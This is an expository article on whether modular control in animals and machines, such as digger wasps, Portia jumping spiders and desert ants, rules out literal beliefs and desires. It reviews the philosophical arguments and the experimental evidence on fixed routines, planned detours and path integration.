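# Whether modular control rules out a mind of the whole animal or machine

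## The argument from modularity to the absence of a mind

Biologists and philosophers explain animal behaviour in two ways, and the digger wasp is a standard example for both. When she is ready to lay her eggs, the wasp brings food to her burrow, sets it down near the opening, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and drags the food in. An observer can describe this by what the wasp wants and knows. She wants to provision her nest, remembers where it is, and checks for intruders before taking the food inside. The observer can also describe the subsystems that produce this behaviour. One recognises landmarks near the nest. Another does path integration, keeping a running sum of the distances and directions she has flown to give her the direct route home. After she lands, a stereotyped routine controls how she moves the food.

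The account of what the wasp wants and knows is an agent-level description, which covers what the whole animal perceives, believes, wants and does. The account of her parts is a subsystem-level description, which covers what the parts compute and pass to one another. Nobody doubts that the agent-level description is convenient, but people dispute whether it is literally true of the wasp, as it can be literally true of a person that she wants lunch and believes there is bread in the kitchen. Aguilera Dreyse (2013), in *Mindedness*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, gives the fullest argument that it is not. He reasons that if the wasp's behaviour comes from separate subsystems that share little information, then the words "want" and "believe" don't refer to anything that belongs to the wasp as a whole. The same reasoning would count against agent-level descriptions of many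 robots, and perhaps of octopuses, parts of human mental life and AI language models. The dispute also matters in practice because people think they owe more to creatures with minds than to things without them.

### The whole and its parts

Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" and "subpersonal" for this contrast in 1969. At the personal level, a person recognises a famous painting. At the subpersonal level, a region of her brain recognises faces, or her early visual system judges depth from the small difference between the images in her two eyes. These examples come from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which also shows how psychologists use the subpersonal level to explain the personal level. In Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, a person can do sums in her head because one component rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information,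 and a third coordinates them.

Some critics call it a fallacy to credit a part with what only the whole can do, such as saying that a brain judges when, in their view, only a person can. Dennett answered that parts of the brain do things similar enough to guessing and deciding to justify extending those words to them. The argument from modularity raises the opposite worry, that observers credit a whole animal or machine with what only its parts do.

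According to Aguilera Dreyse, a personal-level explanation has three marks: it is about the whole agent, it uses the everyday vocabulary of belief and desire, and it applies standards of rationality to the agent, so an action can be a sensible or foolish way for the agent to get what it wants. He uses "agent level" for animals and machines because "person" suggests a human being.

His argument also needs a link between the personal and sub-personal levels, and not everyone accepts one. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends Dennett's early distinction between the two, which she thinks much later work has overlooked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places her among philosophers for whom personal-level explanation shows how a rational being ought to think and act, and so differs in kind from any account of mechanisms. On that view, it is hard to see how facts about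 mechanisms could show that an animal has no beliefs. Aguilera Dreyse holds that whatever is true of the agent must be implemented in its parts, and it follows that some arrangements of parts will not support an agent.

### Modules, and control without a centre

Jerry Fodor made "module" a standard term in a 1983 book. *Modularity of Mind* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009, revised 2025) lists the nine features he attributed to modules. A module deals with a restricted subject matter. It runs automatically, it is fast, and its outputs are simple. It cannot draw on information stored elsewhere, and the rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It has its own fixed neural machinery, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic timetable. Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of these features to an interesting extent, but he gave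 special weight to the inability to use outside information, which he called informational encapsulation. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because that knowledge does not reach the subsystem that estimates length.

Fodor thought that perception and language depend on encapsulated modules and that the formation of beliefs does not. Anything a person knows may turn out to bear on what she should believe next; even botany could in principle constrain astronomy. And to judge a hypothesis by its simplicity or plausibility, she has to compare it with everything else she believes. An encapsulated system doesn't have access to all those beliefs. Fodor was writing about human beings, but on his account an animal that has modules but no unencapsulated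 centre would lack the part of the mind in which he located belief.

Later writers also rejected a non-modular central system in human beings. Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers hold that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning and planning, a thesis called massive modularity. Carruthers does not infer that people have no beliefs, and he can avoid the inference because he uses "module" in a weaker sense, in which a module may use some outside information but not all of it. Others count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module. Evidence that an animal has a special mechanism for some task does not yet show that the mechanism's information is unavailable to the rest of the mind, which is what would threaten the claim that the animal has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that much of the evidence for massively modular animal minds shows only that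 animals have learning mechanisms for particular domains.

For both animals and robots, we can define a module as a subsystem that does one kind of task using mainly its own information. A system has a modular architecture if its behaviour comes largely from modules with limited exchange between them.

A modular system may still have a centre. Fodor's perceptual modules all send their results to a common reasoning system. Bryson, in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, describes similar robots, in which a central planner constructs the goals and simple modules turn them into motor commands. Modularity is therefore different from distributed control, in which no single part receives all the information or issues all the commands. A densely connected network could have distributed control without modules, if no unit were in charge and a change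 in any unit soon affected all the others. Bryson finds that control in modular machines ranges from top-down to arrangements in which each module has a vote.

She also distinguishes "vertical" modules, each of which serves one skill, from "horizontal" ones, such as a memory that serves every skill. An animal might have many separate skills that all use one memory, in which case its information would be shared more widely than the word "modular" suggests. The argument requires poor integration, meaning that information or goals in one part of the system have little effect on what the other parts do, and the absence of a central controller does not establish this.

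### The argument in steps

1. Beliefs and desires belong to whole agents.
2. They apply literally only to a system in which information and goals are integrated across the whole.
3. Modules keep their information largely to themselves, so a modular architecture lacks this integration.
4. Therefore a system with a modular architecture has no literal beliefs or desires.

To reach insects, one must add that insects have such an architecture, which is a claim for biologists to test.

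Aguilera Dreyse argues that defenders of insect minds often rely on a false dilemma. They reason that reflexes and simple conditioning cannot explain how well wasps and bees navigate, so only psychology can. But computation lies between the two, he says, because a system can store information, transform it and act on it without having a mind. His examples are Opportunity and Curiosity, the two rovers that were exploring Mars when he wrote. The rovers do cast doubt on the inference from complex behaviour to a mind. But he treats it as obvious that they have none, and someone who thinks bees have beliefs could fairly ask him for a reason.

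Aguilera Dreyse's positive argument that belief requires integration starts from the claim that subsystems make up an agent only if they work together towards goals that concern the whole. He thinks the wasp's subsystems don't. When she lands, navigation gives way to a rigid routine that has no connection with it, and he finds it more accurate to say that she passed from one subsystem to another than that a single agent finished one job and started the next. On his view, talk of what the wasp wants is then "as if" talk, like saying that a vending machine sells drinks. This conclusion seems hasty, because the flight home and the routine at the burrow do serve a common end, and he gives no measure of how much coordination would be enough.

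His stronger consideration concerns the structure of thought. Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that a thinker must be able to recombine the concepts it has into new thoughts. Under this generality constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F.

Aguilera Dreyse applies this requirement to an imagined honeybee that has one module for recognising flowers and another for navigation, both of which represent yellow. The flower module can register that the flower is yellow, and the navigation module that the hive is yellow. But if each module has its own format and machinery, the bee is using two different capacities and has no single concept of yellow that it brings to both. Carruthers replies that *some* recombination is enough, and that a bee already achieves this within one module if it can represent its hive as green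 at one time and yellow at another. Aguilera Dreyse thinks this gives up the point of the requirement, which is that the thinker should exercise the same capacity each time. He concedes that biologists would have to find out whether an animal's modules share a format. His own reason for doubting that they do is weak, since it rests on an analogy between modules and bodily organs such as the heart and lungs.

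Modules that run separately can also reach inconsistent results, and it is then unclear how they could serve the goals of one individual. Susan Hurley suggested that animals have "islands of practical rationality", meaning that an animal may choose flexibly among means to an end in one domain but be unable to transfer that ability to another. In *Making Sense of Animals*, she maintains that the reasons an animal acts on in such a domain can be its own, even if it lacks general, context-free concepts. Aguilera Dreyse objects that chess computers and autopilots also excel in one domain. He agrees with the psychologists Stanovich and West that a rational agent needs a general system that can override its specialised ones in the individual's interest.

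That is a demanding standard. Aguilera Dreyse cites a 2007 review that found no conclusive evidence in any non-human animal of the self-monitoring that the standard requires, and he remarks that the abilities of rats and birds also look massively modular. If the argument works, it probably applies to other animals as well as insects. His stated conclusion is more cautious. He calls arthropods "poor candidates" for an agent-level description, says their architecture is "presumably" modular, and allows that the question may need more empirical work.

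Even the opening claim, that beliefs belong to whole agents, is disputed. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, looked for a personal level in working cognitive science and found none. He argues that scientists model data, and he knows of no case in which they gave up a better model because it fitted poorly with common sense about persons. Rewording "the bipolar cells in Joe's visual system are firing" as "Joe is in the state of having his bipolar cells fire" adds no new level of reality. Rupert thinks we should accept the states of common-sense psychology only if they appear in the best models of behaviour. If he is right, we cannot determine whether a wasp has beliefs by reflecting on what an agent is before we have those models.

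### Believing, feeling and being one subject

The argument's conclusion is about beliefs and desires. Aguilera Dreyse leaves consciousness out of his inquiry because he assumes it is not essential to thought. People can believe something without being consciously aware of it. Someone who has never considered the matter still believes that oranges are not green, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, and she shows it by leaving the oranges alone when she has to pick out green fruit. A wasp might be conscious without having beliefs, and the argument does not rule out that an animal with no beliefs could be in pain.

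Whether an animal is one subject is a further question. If Hurley's islands exist, each with its own information and goals, there may be one believer who cannot bring together everything it believes, or several small believers sharing a body. Aguilera Dreyse would say that there is no believer, which would also leave open whether something in the animal feels. Rupert notes that philosophers have associated consciousness, a special kind of content, action for reasons, rational coherence and responsibility with the same personal level. When all of these are grouped together, it is easy to mistake evidence against one for evidence against the others.

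### Ways to answer the argument

How convincing one finds the argument depends partly on one's general view of mental states. According to functionalism, a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, whatever realises it. Since only organisation matters on this view, a wasp's small brain or a robot's silicon does not rule out belief, but modular control might. Functionalists may disagree, however, about how much the role of belief includes. A state inside a single module might count as a belief if a belief is whatever combines with a desire to steer behaviour, but not if a belief must also be available to the animal's other projects.

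Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist, either in general or in a given class of systems. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) set out the general version, in which "belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory, folk psychology. On this view, the theory is seriously mistaken and a mature science of behaviour will not refer to the states the theory describes, so there are no such states. The argument from modularity is eliminativist about modular systems only. It works only if folk psychology is broadly right about human beings, because they are the standard that the wasp fails to meet.

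One reply is that the animals are more integrated than the argument's premises imply. Researchers can test this by checking whether what an animal learns in one task changes what it does in another.

Other critics, including Hurley, deny that belief requires integration across the whole system. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that everyday psychology puts no substantive constraint on the underlying architecture. She was answering a challenge from neural-network models of the human mind, but her answer would apply here too. Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, credits navigating insects and spiders with beliefs, desires and plans, and his *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* sketches a module that could handle them. It takes the animal's strongest desire, searches for a belief about what action would satisfy it, and checks whether the animal has a motor routine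 for that action. So a modular architecture can, in principle, contain a part that combines beliefs with desires. But the search may call on memory and many other modules, and the more of them it uses, the more integrated the system becomes. Carruthers's sketch may therefore count less against the need for integration than against the assumption that modules cannot provide it.

Someone could also accept the conclusion and still talk about what the wasp wants as a useful shorthand. They would then have to decide what to say about rats and birds.

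The argument may be sound for some systems and fail for others. Integration comes in degrees, and we have no reason to expect the same degree in a spider, an ant and a robot, or across all of one animal's behaviours. If so, asking whether an animal is modular would be too coarse, and it would be more useful to ask which information affects which behaviour.

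## Fixed routines and planned detours in digger wasps and jumping spiders

In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published a famous experiment on the digger wasp's habit of visiting her burrow before she takes food inside. He watched a wasp of the genus *Sphex* leave a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow and go down alone. While she was below, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She came out, dragged it back to the mouth of the burrow and went down again without it, so he moved it again. Fabre did this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

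Many philosophers and cognitive scientists concluded that the wasp does not understand what she is doing. If she wanted to stock her nest and knew that she had just checked it, she would have no reason to inspect it a second time, let alone a fortieth. They thought it more likely that each step triggers the next and that nothing in the wasp keeps track of what the sequence is for. If they are right, the wasp's behavior supports the argument from modularity.

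### The wasps that stopped repeating

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to Fabre's account and found that the results were mixed from the start. In the first colony, every wasp Fabre tried kept repeating the inspection. In a second colony some distance away, the wasps stopped doing so after a few trials and took the cricket straight in. The next day, in another place, he found a wasp that repeated the inspection every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that stopped were a minority, though he didn't explain why. Keijzer notes that this suited Fabre's general view that instinct rather than reasoning governs insects.

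The exceptions disappeared as other people retold the story. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment with a related wasp, which stopped making the extra inspections after a few trials. H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described both results in *The Science of Life* (1931), one directly after the other. The engineer Wooldridge listed that book among his references in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). He described the forty repetitions but left out Fabre's name and the Peckhams' wasp, and he compared the routine to a set of subroutines in a computer's memory.

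Daniel Dennett quoted Wooldridge's version in 1973 and returned to it for thirty years. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett then used the word to raise a worry about free will, that humans might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Their readers had little reason to doubt the story and couldn't easily trace it. Aguilera Dreyse also cites Wooldridge and writes that the wasp will "invariably" repeat the routine.

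Biologists meanwhile kept testing wasps. The table gives the main results Keijzer collected, including those of the ethologists Baerends and Teschner and the biologist Jane Brockmann.

| Experimenter | Wasps | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, several colonies | Endless repetition in some colonies; in another, wasps took the prey in after a few trials |
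| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Took the prey in after four repeats, four on the next day and seven on the last day |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats, then took the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | One *Podalonia affinis* | Fifteen repeats, then seized the prey before he could move it |
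| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Twelve repeated all fifteen times, ten took the prey in early, five gave up looking for it, four did not finish for other reasons |

Brockmann's experiment was the most systematic. She put the prey in fifteen positions in random order, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, and finally put it back where the wasp herself had left it. The wasps always took it in from that last position. So even those that repeated the inspection fifteen times were responding to where the prey lay. When Brockmann retested fourteen of the wasps, four kept repeating the inspection and five stopped.

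The evidence rules out the general claim that digger wasps cannot break out of the loop, but rigid behaviour does exist. In a later book, *More Hunting Wasps*, Fabre describes playing the same trick on a wasp of another genus, *Tachytes*, which persisted however often he tried it. The Peckhams' wasp broke out each time, but she needed more trials on the last day than on the first, so there is no sign that she remembered the solution.

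The repeated visit may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps enter the burrow head first, turn round inside, and come out head first to seize the prey. Going in puts these wasps in position to pull, and without the visit they would need another way of turning round. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again keeps the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. Parasites are also common, which could make another check worthwhile. These possible uses don't show that the wasp understands what the routine is for, because natural selection could have produced a fixed routine for the same reasons.

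The behavior of one of Teschner's wasps is harder to explain as a fixed routine. She nested on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away on its own. Six times she brought it to the entrance, turned round, and failed to grab it in time. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned. This is a single observation, and she may have found the new grip by chance, but changing how she handled the prey did solve her problem.

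Keijzer also suggests why the anecdote has been so persuasive. People sort things into agents and non-agents quickly and without much thought, and being able to control something seems to affect how they sort it. In a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson, displays that normally looked alive stopped looking alive to people who could start them at will. The experimenter who moves the cricket similarly seems to have complete control over the wasp. This is only a hypothesis about the story's appeal, but it is a reason to distrust the feeling that the wasp has been shown to be a machine.

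### The tower over the burrow

An Australian digger wasp is a better example of rigidity. She builds a tower over her burrow and finishes it with a hanging bell. The bell keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp, which cannot grip its smooth inner surface or reach far enough inside. Carruthers uses the digger wasp as a possible case of perception without thought. The wasp sees or feels the surfaces she is working on and adjusts her movements to them, but a simple stopping rule ends each stage of the work.

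The wasp's first rule is to build the tower until it is three times the length of her body. If an experimenter gradually buries the tower while she is building it, she keeps adding to it, as she should. If the experimenter buries it after she has moved on to the bell, she does not react, and she finishes a bell that lies half on the ground and cannot keep anything out. If the experimenter drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole instead of patching it.

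The wasp responds to the tower's height above the ground while she builds the tower but not while she builds the bell, although the bell is useless if the tower is too low. If she compared her work with an idea of the finished structure, we would expect her to notice the problem. The second tower makes sense if any hole of the right kind starts the building sequence, whether it is the mouth of a burrow or damage to a wall. Given the history of the *Sphex* story, it would help to know how many wasps behaved this way and whether any of them managed a repair, but this is the kind of failure that the argument from modularity predicts.

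### From one routine to the whole wasp

Carruthers accepts that the tower-builder's behaviour is rigid "in this context", but denies that this settles whether insects in general have beliefs and desires. Human beings have fixed routines too. People sneeze and cough in set ways, and everyone makes much the same movements of the mouth and tongue when disgusted, yet nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. In his view, an animal can have two routes to action, one in which bodily states trigger a routine directly and another in which beliefs and desires select what to do, so evidence about the first does not show whether the animal has the second.

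That rebuts the argument that a single rigid behaviour shows an animal to be mindless. Aguilera Dreyse relies instead on the moment when the wasp lands, when he thinks she merely switches from one subsystem to another. He adds that the two subsystems need different kinds of explanation, because her navigation is computational, whereas the dragging is a fixed pattern of the kind biologists explain without computation.

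Dragging in the prey is more like swallowing than sneezing, because it completes what the wasp was doing, whereas a sneeze interrupts what a person is doing. Someone decides to eat, chooses the food and chews it, and then a largely automatic sequence of muscle movements takes over. Control of her behaviour has passed to a different subsystem, but she still ate her lunch because she was hungry. A switch between subsystems therefore cannot by itself show that there is no agent. But we have plenty of other evidence that the person wanted lunch, so the comparison removes an objection to the wasp's having desires without giving any positive reason to think the wasp has them.

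Aguilera Dreyse's inference therefore depends on his claim that the systems are not integrated. The *Ammophila* wasps that Baerends studied with his wife are a problem for that claim. A female looks after several nests at once, each at a different stage, and returns to them over several days. On some visits she brings no prey and inspects the nest. The Baerendses replaced natural nests with plaster ones so they could count the caterpillars inside and change their number. They found that the wasp checked how much food was left and how far the larva had grown, then adjusted how much she brought. The effect of one inspection lasted through that day and even into the next.

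In this species, what the wasp finds inside a burrow affects her later hunting, and she has to keep it separate from what she found in her other burrows. That is more exchange between the nest and the rest of her life than Aguilera Dreyse's description allows. He could reply that *Ammophila* is not *Sphex*, or that a narrow connection carries only one kind of information, roughly how much food to bring. The second reply may be right, but it would change a claim that the systems are not integrated into a claim about how much passes between them. The same wasp will repeat the burrow visit up to twenty times when someone moves her caterpillar, so an animal can be inflexible in one part of a task and well informed in another.

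### Portia's detours

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* contrast most strongly with the tower-builder. They prey mainly on other spiders and often reach them by a roundabout route. Jumping spiders see unusually well for their size, with two large forward-facing eyes that pick out detail and three smaller pairs that detect movement. In the wild, *Portia fimbriata* from Queensland takes detours of more than a metre, some of which first lead away from the prey.

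Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether these spiders can tell a route that leads to prey from one that does not. They put each spider on a platform 25 centimetres high. From there it could see two raised walkways made of bent metal rod, each starting with a vertical pole and ending above a dish. A dead spider hung over one dish on a human hair as a lure, and a hidden magnetic coil jiggled it until the test spider turned towards it. To reach the lure, the test spider had to climb down, cross the floor, and choose a pole. After leaving the platform, it could not see the lure again until it was well along the correct walkway.

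The experimenters tested 624 adult females that were reared in the laboratory, new to detours, and had not eaten for ten days. Between tests, the experimenters wiped the apparatus with acetone because *Portia* leaves chemical traces that the next spider might follow. They counted a spider as having chosen a route when it first touched a pole. After each test they offered the spider live spider prey, and used the result only if she stalked it, to make sure she had been in a state to hunt.

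The experimenters used twelve arrangements to detect simple rules. A spider that always walked towards the prey would fail when the correct pole stood in roughly the opposite direction. One that climbed the first pole it came to would fail when it had to walk past the wrong pole to reach the right one. In most of the trials in which a spider chose a pole, it chose the correct one. The experimenters also made six comparisons to test whether moving the lure from one dish to the other changed the choice. They found a statistically significant effect in five, and in the sixth too few spiders chose any pole.

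Harder routes made spiders more likely to choose neither pole, but did not seem to produce more wrong choices. Time of day also had a large effect, which the experimenters had not expected. Only five of the 64 spiders tested between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. touched a pole, and Tarsitano and Jackson left these hours out of their main analysis.

In a 1999 experiment described by Carruthers, Tarsitano and Andrew studied what the spiders do before they set off. The spider again started on a tower, with prey in front of it and a support pole on either side. In one arrangement both poles led to the prey. In the other two, a gap broke the route on the left or on the right. The spiders went left and right equally often when both routes were complete, but markedly preferred the complete route when the other had a gap. Video recordings of their gaze showed them looking along the beams from the prey outwards.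 When their gaze reached a gap, they looked back at the prey. They eventually concentrated on the complete route and traced it by eye from its end to its beginning, until they found the pole they would have to climb.

### A plan or a rule for looking

Carruthers concludes that jumping spiders plan their routes in advance. On his account, they find a continuous path, remember the layout, and recognise its parts from a different angle on the way. But a simpler process might produce the same choices.

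Hill, who studied detours in jumping spiders in the 1970s, argued that a detour takes no great insight. On his account, a spider that cannot go straight to its prey heads for another object that will bring it closer, which he called a secondary goal. This explains short, simple detours, but it does not easily explain Tarsitano and Jackson's reversed routes, where the first object the spider had to reach took it further from the prey.

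Recordings of the spider's gaze suggest a better rule. The spider looks at the prey and lets its gaze run outwards along whatever is connected to it. If its gaze meets a gap, it looks back at the prey and starts again. When its gaze reaches the foot of a pole, the spider walks to that pole and climbs. This rule selects the correct pole even when the pole is behind the spider or beyond the wrong one. The spider would not need to remember the route, because once it had climbed the pole, the walkway would lead it the rest of the way.

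The spider would still need to remember at least where the chosen pole is, because it has to climb down from the platform and cross the floor to reach it. From ground level, the pole looks different and the prey is out of sight. The disagreement is therefore about whether the spider remembers just that one target or the sequence of poles and beams that leads to the prey. Tarsitano and Jackson scored the first pole that a spider touched, which a spider could get right by remembering one target.

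Another of their results suggests that the spiders remember more than which pole to climb. Spiders that had chosen the wrong pole were much more likely to abandon the route than those that had chosen the correct one, even at places from which neither group could see the lure. Those on the wrong route usually gave up at the top of the first pole. If they remembered only which pole to climb, it is hard to see why they would stop there.

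However, the spiders' own choices determined which group they were in. Those that chose wrongly may have looked less carefully or been less interested in the prey, and so might have given up sooner on any route. They may also have remembered the prey's direction and turned back when the walkway seemed to lead elsewhere. This is a realistic possibility, since during a detour jumping spiders do turn towards the place where they last saw their prey. An experimenter could deal with the possible differences in care or interest by letting spiders choose a pole and then altering half of the routes without the spiders seeing the change.

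A second fork in the walkway would give a more direct test. Suppose the fork comes after the first pole, where the spider cannot see the prey, and the correct branch starts by leading away from the prey. A spider that had stored only the pole's location should choose at random. If it also remembered the prey's direction, it should tend to take the wrong branch. Only a spider that remembered something about the route itself should regularly choose the correct branch.

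Another test would start with two complete routes and a third pole that leads nowhere. After the spider has climbed down, the experimenter would remove the pole it is heading for. A spider that knew only its target would have to search, or go back up and look again. One that remembered the layout could go directly to the pole on the other complete route and ignore the one that leads nowhere.

*Portia* may also be able to judge whether it needs a detour. *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019) describes a test of this in another species, *Portia africana*. The lure is visible at the start of a trial but not later, water limits where the spider can walk, and some spiders see pieces of leaf instead of prey. The scanning rule does not specify when the spider should use it. If a spider took the detour only after seeing prey, and only when water blocked the direct route,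 something that registers both the obstacle and the goal would have to control the rule.

Even if the scanning rule is correct, *Portia* would be much less rigid than the wasp with her tower. A fixed way of looking can produce a different route for every layout, depending on where the prey is and which path is unbroken. The route can also depend on what the spider sees of the prey's condition. In the Philippines, *Portia labiata* hunts a spider that defends itself by spitting, and usually takes a detour to approach it from behind. Females of this prey species carry their eggs in their mouthparts and have to let go of them before they can spit. Females carrying eggs are therefore safer to attack, and *Portia* sometimes takes a faster, direct route to them.

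All of this behaviour is part of hunting, so a defender of the argument from modularity could say that *Portia* has one very capable module. The detours do not refute that, but they show that a small arthropod can retain a goal it cannot see and choose its movements accordingly, which someone who knew only the *Sphex* story would not have expected. Carruthers admits that some of *Portia*'s other tactics, such as crossing a web when the wind hides its footsteps, might be fixed action patterns. If they are, the same spider uses both fixed routines and planned detours.

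A rigid routine is evidence about the information that controls that routine. The tower-builder's failure is good evidence that the state of her tower does not affect her work on the bell. It is much weaker evidence that she can't combine information when she hunts or finds her way home, and someone would have to test her on those tasks to show that. Test conditions matter too. An experimenter who had studied *Portia* only around midday would have seen almost no detours and might have concluded that the spider couldn't make them.

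## Separate guidance systems in desert ants

Desert ants use several guidance systems to get home, and experimenters can give one of them false information without affecting the others. They can then test whether the other systems correct the error, which is hard to learn from a wasp's burrow routine or a spider's choice of pole. Most of this work concerns *Cataglyphis fortis*, an ant of the North African salt pans that searches alone for dead insects and other arthropods. Its outward path may wander for 100 metres or more, but once it has found food, it runs almost straight back to its nest, a small hole in flat, nearly featureless ground.

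### How an ant gets home

The ant relies mainly on path integration, as the digger wasp does in flight. It keeps a running total of its movements, which gives it a home vector, the distance and direction of the nest from its present position. If an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its home vector is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres on a compass bearing of about 217 degrees, between south and south-west. The vector shrinks as the ant runs home and reaches zero where the nest should be.

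Suppose an experimenter moves the ant from the food to a point 20 metres further east. The ant did not walk those 20 metres, so its total does not include them. It still runs 50 metres on a bearing of 217 degrees and ends up 20 metres east of the nest. The right course from its new position would have been 64 metres on a bearing of 231 degrees.

To keep the total, the ant has to measure distance. According to Dhein's *How Ants Can Help Solve the Mystery of Intentionality*, biologists thought an insect might do this by the energy it spends, by visual flow (the speed at which objects move across its field of vision), or by some record of its leg movements. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf showed in 2006 that *Cataglyphis* uses its leg movements, in effect counting its steps. It also uses visual flow. According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, the two measures appear to have evolved independently,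 and each has its own memory.

The ant finds its direction mostly from the sky. In 1911 Felix Santschi hid the sun from ants and used a mirror to show it to them from another side, and they changed course to match. Ants also see polarised light, which vibrates mainly in one direction. Scattering in the atmosphere polarises sunlight in a pattern of concentric circles around the sun, and a special region along the upper edge of the ant's eye detects this pattern. An ant can therefore find its direction from a patch of sky without seeing the sun. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* lists the wind and the earth's magnetic field as further compasses.

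Small errors build up on a long walk, so the home vector usually brings the ant near the nest but not exactly to it. Where there are landmarks, the ant can compare what it sees with stored views. Close to home, it can follow the plume of carbon dioxide from the nest entrance. If it still hasn't found the nest, it starts a systematic search. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* describes the search as a series of widening loops that regularly return to the point where the nest should have been.

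### Ants with a wrong home vector

Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002), in *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation*, repeatedly displaced the same ants to see whether they would learn to compensate. They put a feeder 5 metres south of the nest, caught each ant there, and carried it 7.5 metres east in a covered tube. The first time, the ants ran north, which would have been the correct direction from the feeder, and then searched around a point well east of the nest. The direct route home from where they were released was about 56 degrees west of north.

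They never learned to do that, even though some ants made the trip more than fifty times. Within four trips, their course had settled at an average of only 9.6 degrees towards the nest. Their searches improved more. From the second trip on, they searched mostly on the side where the nest was, which shortened their way home considerably, but on the eighteenth trip they still walked an average of 37 metres to cover 9. When the experimenters let the ants run home directly from the feeder, both adjustments largely disappeared. So the ants respond to their errors quickly, but only slightly. Wehner and colleagues describe path integration and systematic search as two modules that the ant uses one after the other.

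Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf misled the ants about distance instead of position. After the ants had reached the food, they lengthened some ants' legs with pig-bristle stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. On the way home, the ants on stilts ran past the nest and the ants on stumps stopped short of it. If stilts made each stride a fifth longer, for example, an ant with 50 metres to go would take the usual number of steps and stop after 60 metres.

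Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, reversed the home vector. They made ants follow a familiar route, marked by landmarks, from the feeder to the nest, and then had them repeat it. Suppose the nest is 10 metres north of the feeder. The first run home brings the vector to zero. The second adds another 10 metres north, so by the ant's running total it has gone 10 metres past the nest and should turn back. The ants in the experiment did run away from home. Andel and Wehner concluded that ants follow the current state of the path integrator rather than storing the locations of the nest and the feeder, as on a map.

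For the three minutes that Andel and Wehner watched them afterwards, the ants ran back and forth along the line of the vector. Ants do the same after any run on a home vector, including a successful one, so this behaviour doesn't show that they were trying to correct their mistake. In another experiment, displaced ants kept searching for up to two hours without finding the nest.

### Whether the home vector represents anything

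A belief is about something and can be false. If the home vector isn't about the nest, it cannot be a belief about where the nest is, however well the ant's systems are integrated. In 1990 the psychologist Charles Gallistel gave a generous account of representation, on which a state represents part of the environment if its structure mirrors that part's structure and it serves to guide the animal's behaviour. The home vector meets both conditions, because it changes with the ant's distance and direction from the nest and the ant steers by it.

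The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 2010 that such states are representations in name only. A representation has conditions under which it is correct, and Burge thinks these conditions don't help explain what the ant does, since it runs the same way whether or not the nest is there.

Knoll and Rey (2017), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Animal Minds*, think this is unfair to Gallistel as it stands. If a representation is just a state that mirrors the environment and guides behaviour, then it explains whatever that state explains, just as salt still explains what it did before we learned that it is sodium chloride. But they think Burge is right about the kind of representation that matters for minds. An animal can represent things that aren't there, which a state cannot do merely by correlating with what is there. A correlation also cannot be mistaken. Even the displaced ant's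 vector correlates perfectly well with where the nest would have been if nobody had moved the ant.

Knoll and Rey propose that if an animal genuinely represents something, such as the direction of its nest, it should, other things being equal, behave differently when that representation is false. They argue that *Cataglyphis* fails this test. The ant follows its home vector to the end and then performs the same search whether the vector was right or wrong, so we can predict everything it does from the stimuli that reached its legs and eyes. They consider the honeybee a more likely case of genuine representation, but admit that the evidence about both insects is incomplete.

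Knoll and Rey also consider the obvious reply that an ant on an empty salt pan has nothing to correct itself with. Their answer depends on the ant's two sky compasses. Wehner and Müller (2006), in *The significance of direct sunlight and polarized skylight*, found that ants rely predominantly on polarised light. Ants that saw only part of the polarisation pattern on the way out made systematic errors on the way home. They made the same errors when they could also see the sun, although the sun alone would have let them steer correctly. Knoll and Rey also take from this work that an ant that has gone out by polarised light and then loses it cannot run home by the sun. In that case the ant would have the information it needed but fail to use it.

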